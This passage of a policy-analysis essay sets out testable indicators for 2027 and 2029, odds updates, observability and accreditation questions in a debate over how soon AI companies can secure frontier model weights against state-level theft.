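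Even if planners on either side object that nothing like this has been done before, an AI company can break its plan into familiar parts, such as a shielded building or a vetting programme, and compare each with past projects of the same kind. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) uses its title as the name for this habit, which it defines as planners' tendency to see their decisions as singular. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) found that projects overran more when their leaders thought them unique, though some of those projects may really have been unusual, and harder for that reason.

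### Indicators for the end of 2027 and 2029

Neither side has published a list of dated predictions, so the entries below are inferences from each side's arguments and from the lead times for buildings and chips. The figures are thresholds chosen to make the predictions testable.

| Indicator | Three-year view, end of 2027 | Multi-decade view, end of 2027 | Three-year view, end of 2029 | Multi-decade view, end of 2029 |
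|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 site under construction | Full-scale site under construction, pilot site in use | A pilot site at most | Full-scale site ready to switch on | Site late, or open with major exemptions |
| Chips with accelerator-controlled isolation on sale | Announced, with a delivery date | Isolation still depends on the server's main processor | On sale in large numbers | Scarce, or on sale with serious flaws |
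| Frontier training run inside an isolated network | A smaller model trained there as a rehearsal | Only finished models run there | One frontier model trained there from start to finish | None |
| Measured loss of research speed | Below 50% and falling | Above 50%, or nobody has measured it | Below 20% | Still above 50%, so companies avoid isolation |
| Cost of finding a new serious flaw in hardened software | At least twice the 2026 level | No lasting rise | At least ten times the 2026 level | No lasting rise |
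| Independent accreditation | An outside body has rules and has begun an assessment | Companies certify their own sites | One site accredited after a state-grade red-team exercise | None, or only against weaker attackers |

A frontier training run inside an isolated network would be the best evidence for distinguishing the two views. Suppose the chance of such a run by the end of 2029 is 50% on the three-year view and 5% on the multi-decade view. If the run happens, the odds shift towards the three-year view by a factor of ten. If it doesn't, they shift towards the multi-decade view by a factor of 1.9. A shielded building would be less informative, because the multi-decade view is mainly about software and organisations and allows for a rich company putting one up. If the chances of a full-scale site by that date were 80% on the three-year view and 50% on the multi-decade view, finding one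 would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.6. These factors can't simply be multiplied, because one large government programme could pay for the site, the chips and the training run.

### Who can see the indicators

Outsiders can check some of this themselves. Building permits, power contracts and satellite images reveal a large construction site, but not whether its rooms meet the shielding rules. Chips are easier to check once they are on sale. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to test a sample before accepting delivery, to confirm that the server can't read the chip's memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code. Independent researchers could buy the same chips, run the same tests and publish the results.

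Only the companies can measure how much isolation slows their research. Anthropic has tested this in its prototype but has not given a figure. Comer and Young concluded from their design study that engineers can balance security against usability, but researchers would have to work in a real system to find out how much time they lose. Brundage thought no company could accept a measure that halved its research speed, so a 50% slowdown is a reasonable dividing line. A company could announce that it had trained a model in isolation, but outsiders would need an auditor to confirm that nobody had opened a temporary connection to the internet.

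The cost of finding a flaw is partly public, but brokers' prices are a poor guide to it because they also rise when more buyers want flaws. A better test would be to give AI tools the same budget each year to search the same widely used programs. If an old model finds fewer serious flaws each year, the software is improving. If the newest model still finds as many as before, attackers with similar models have kept up. The test would not show how many flaws a state already holds, which only that state's government knows for certain.

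Accreditation could turn some of this private evidence into a public result, but an accreditor needs rules to apply. For a workshop in July 2026, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on three candidates: the SL5 overlay, RAND's SL3 standard and a framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. It is unclear which attackers the CAISI framework is meant to stop. Of the other two, only the SL5 overlay is meant to stop the strongest states, and its current draft lets a company's own security chief accredit the site. If a later version requires an outside accreditor, that would be a small early sign for the three-year view. An accreditation would mean much more if the accreditor published the class of attacker it had tested against, even if it kept the details secret.

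### Disagreements about facts and about words

More evidence would settle only part of the dispute, because some of it comes from different meanings of "secured".

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will chips that protect weights from their own server be on sale by 2029? | Fact | Products and independent tests |
| Does isolation halve the speed of research? | Fact | Measurements inside companies |
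| Can AI use up the flaws that states rely on? | Fact | Repeated searches of the same software |
| Does an option that nobody has switched on count as security? | Meaning | An agreed definition |
| Is a company secure if its weights are safe but its insights leak? | Meaning | An agreed list of assets |
| Is an 85% chance of holding out for two years enough? | Judgement about acceptable risk | A decision by whoever bears the risk |

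Even people on the same side describe the intended level of security differently. IST describes the Task Force's goal as security "capable of withstanding" operations by the most capable states. The Task Force's draft standard says only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" them. A critic could accept that companies will have the option of SL5 by 2028 and still deny that any of them will be able to withstand a leading state by then.

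Suppose that by the end of 2029 one company has finished an SL5 site and trained a model there, but it still serves customers from ordinary data centres, and a foreign intelligence service has learned its main research methods from an employee. Even though they would agree on these facts, a supporter of the three-year view could call this a success because the option of SL5 security exists and the best model's weights are safe, while a supporter of the multi-decade view could call it a failure because most of the company is still exposed.

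Once the two commenters on LessWrong had agreed on which attacker they meant, their remaining disagreement was about facts. The two sides could bet on whether, by the end of 2029, a state-grade red team with an ordinary employee's login will have spent six months trying to steal the weights of a frontier model in daily use and failed.
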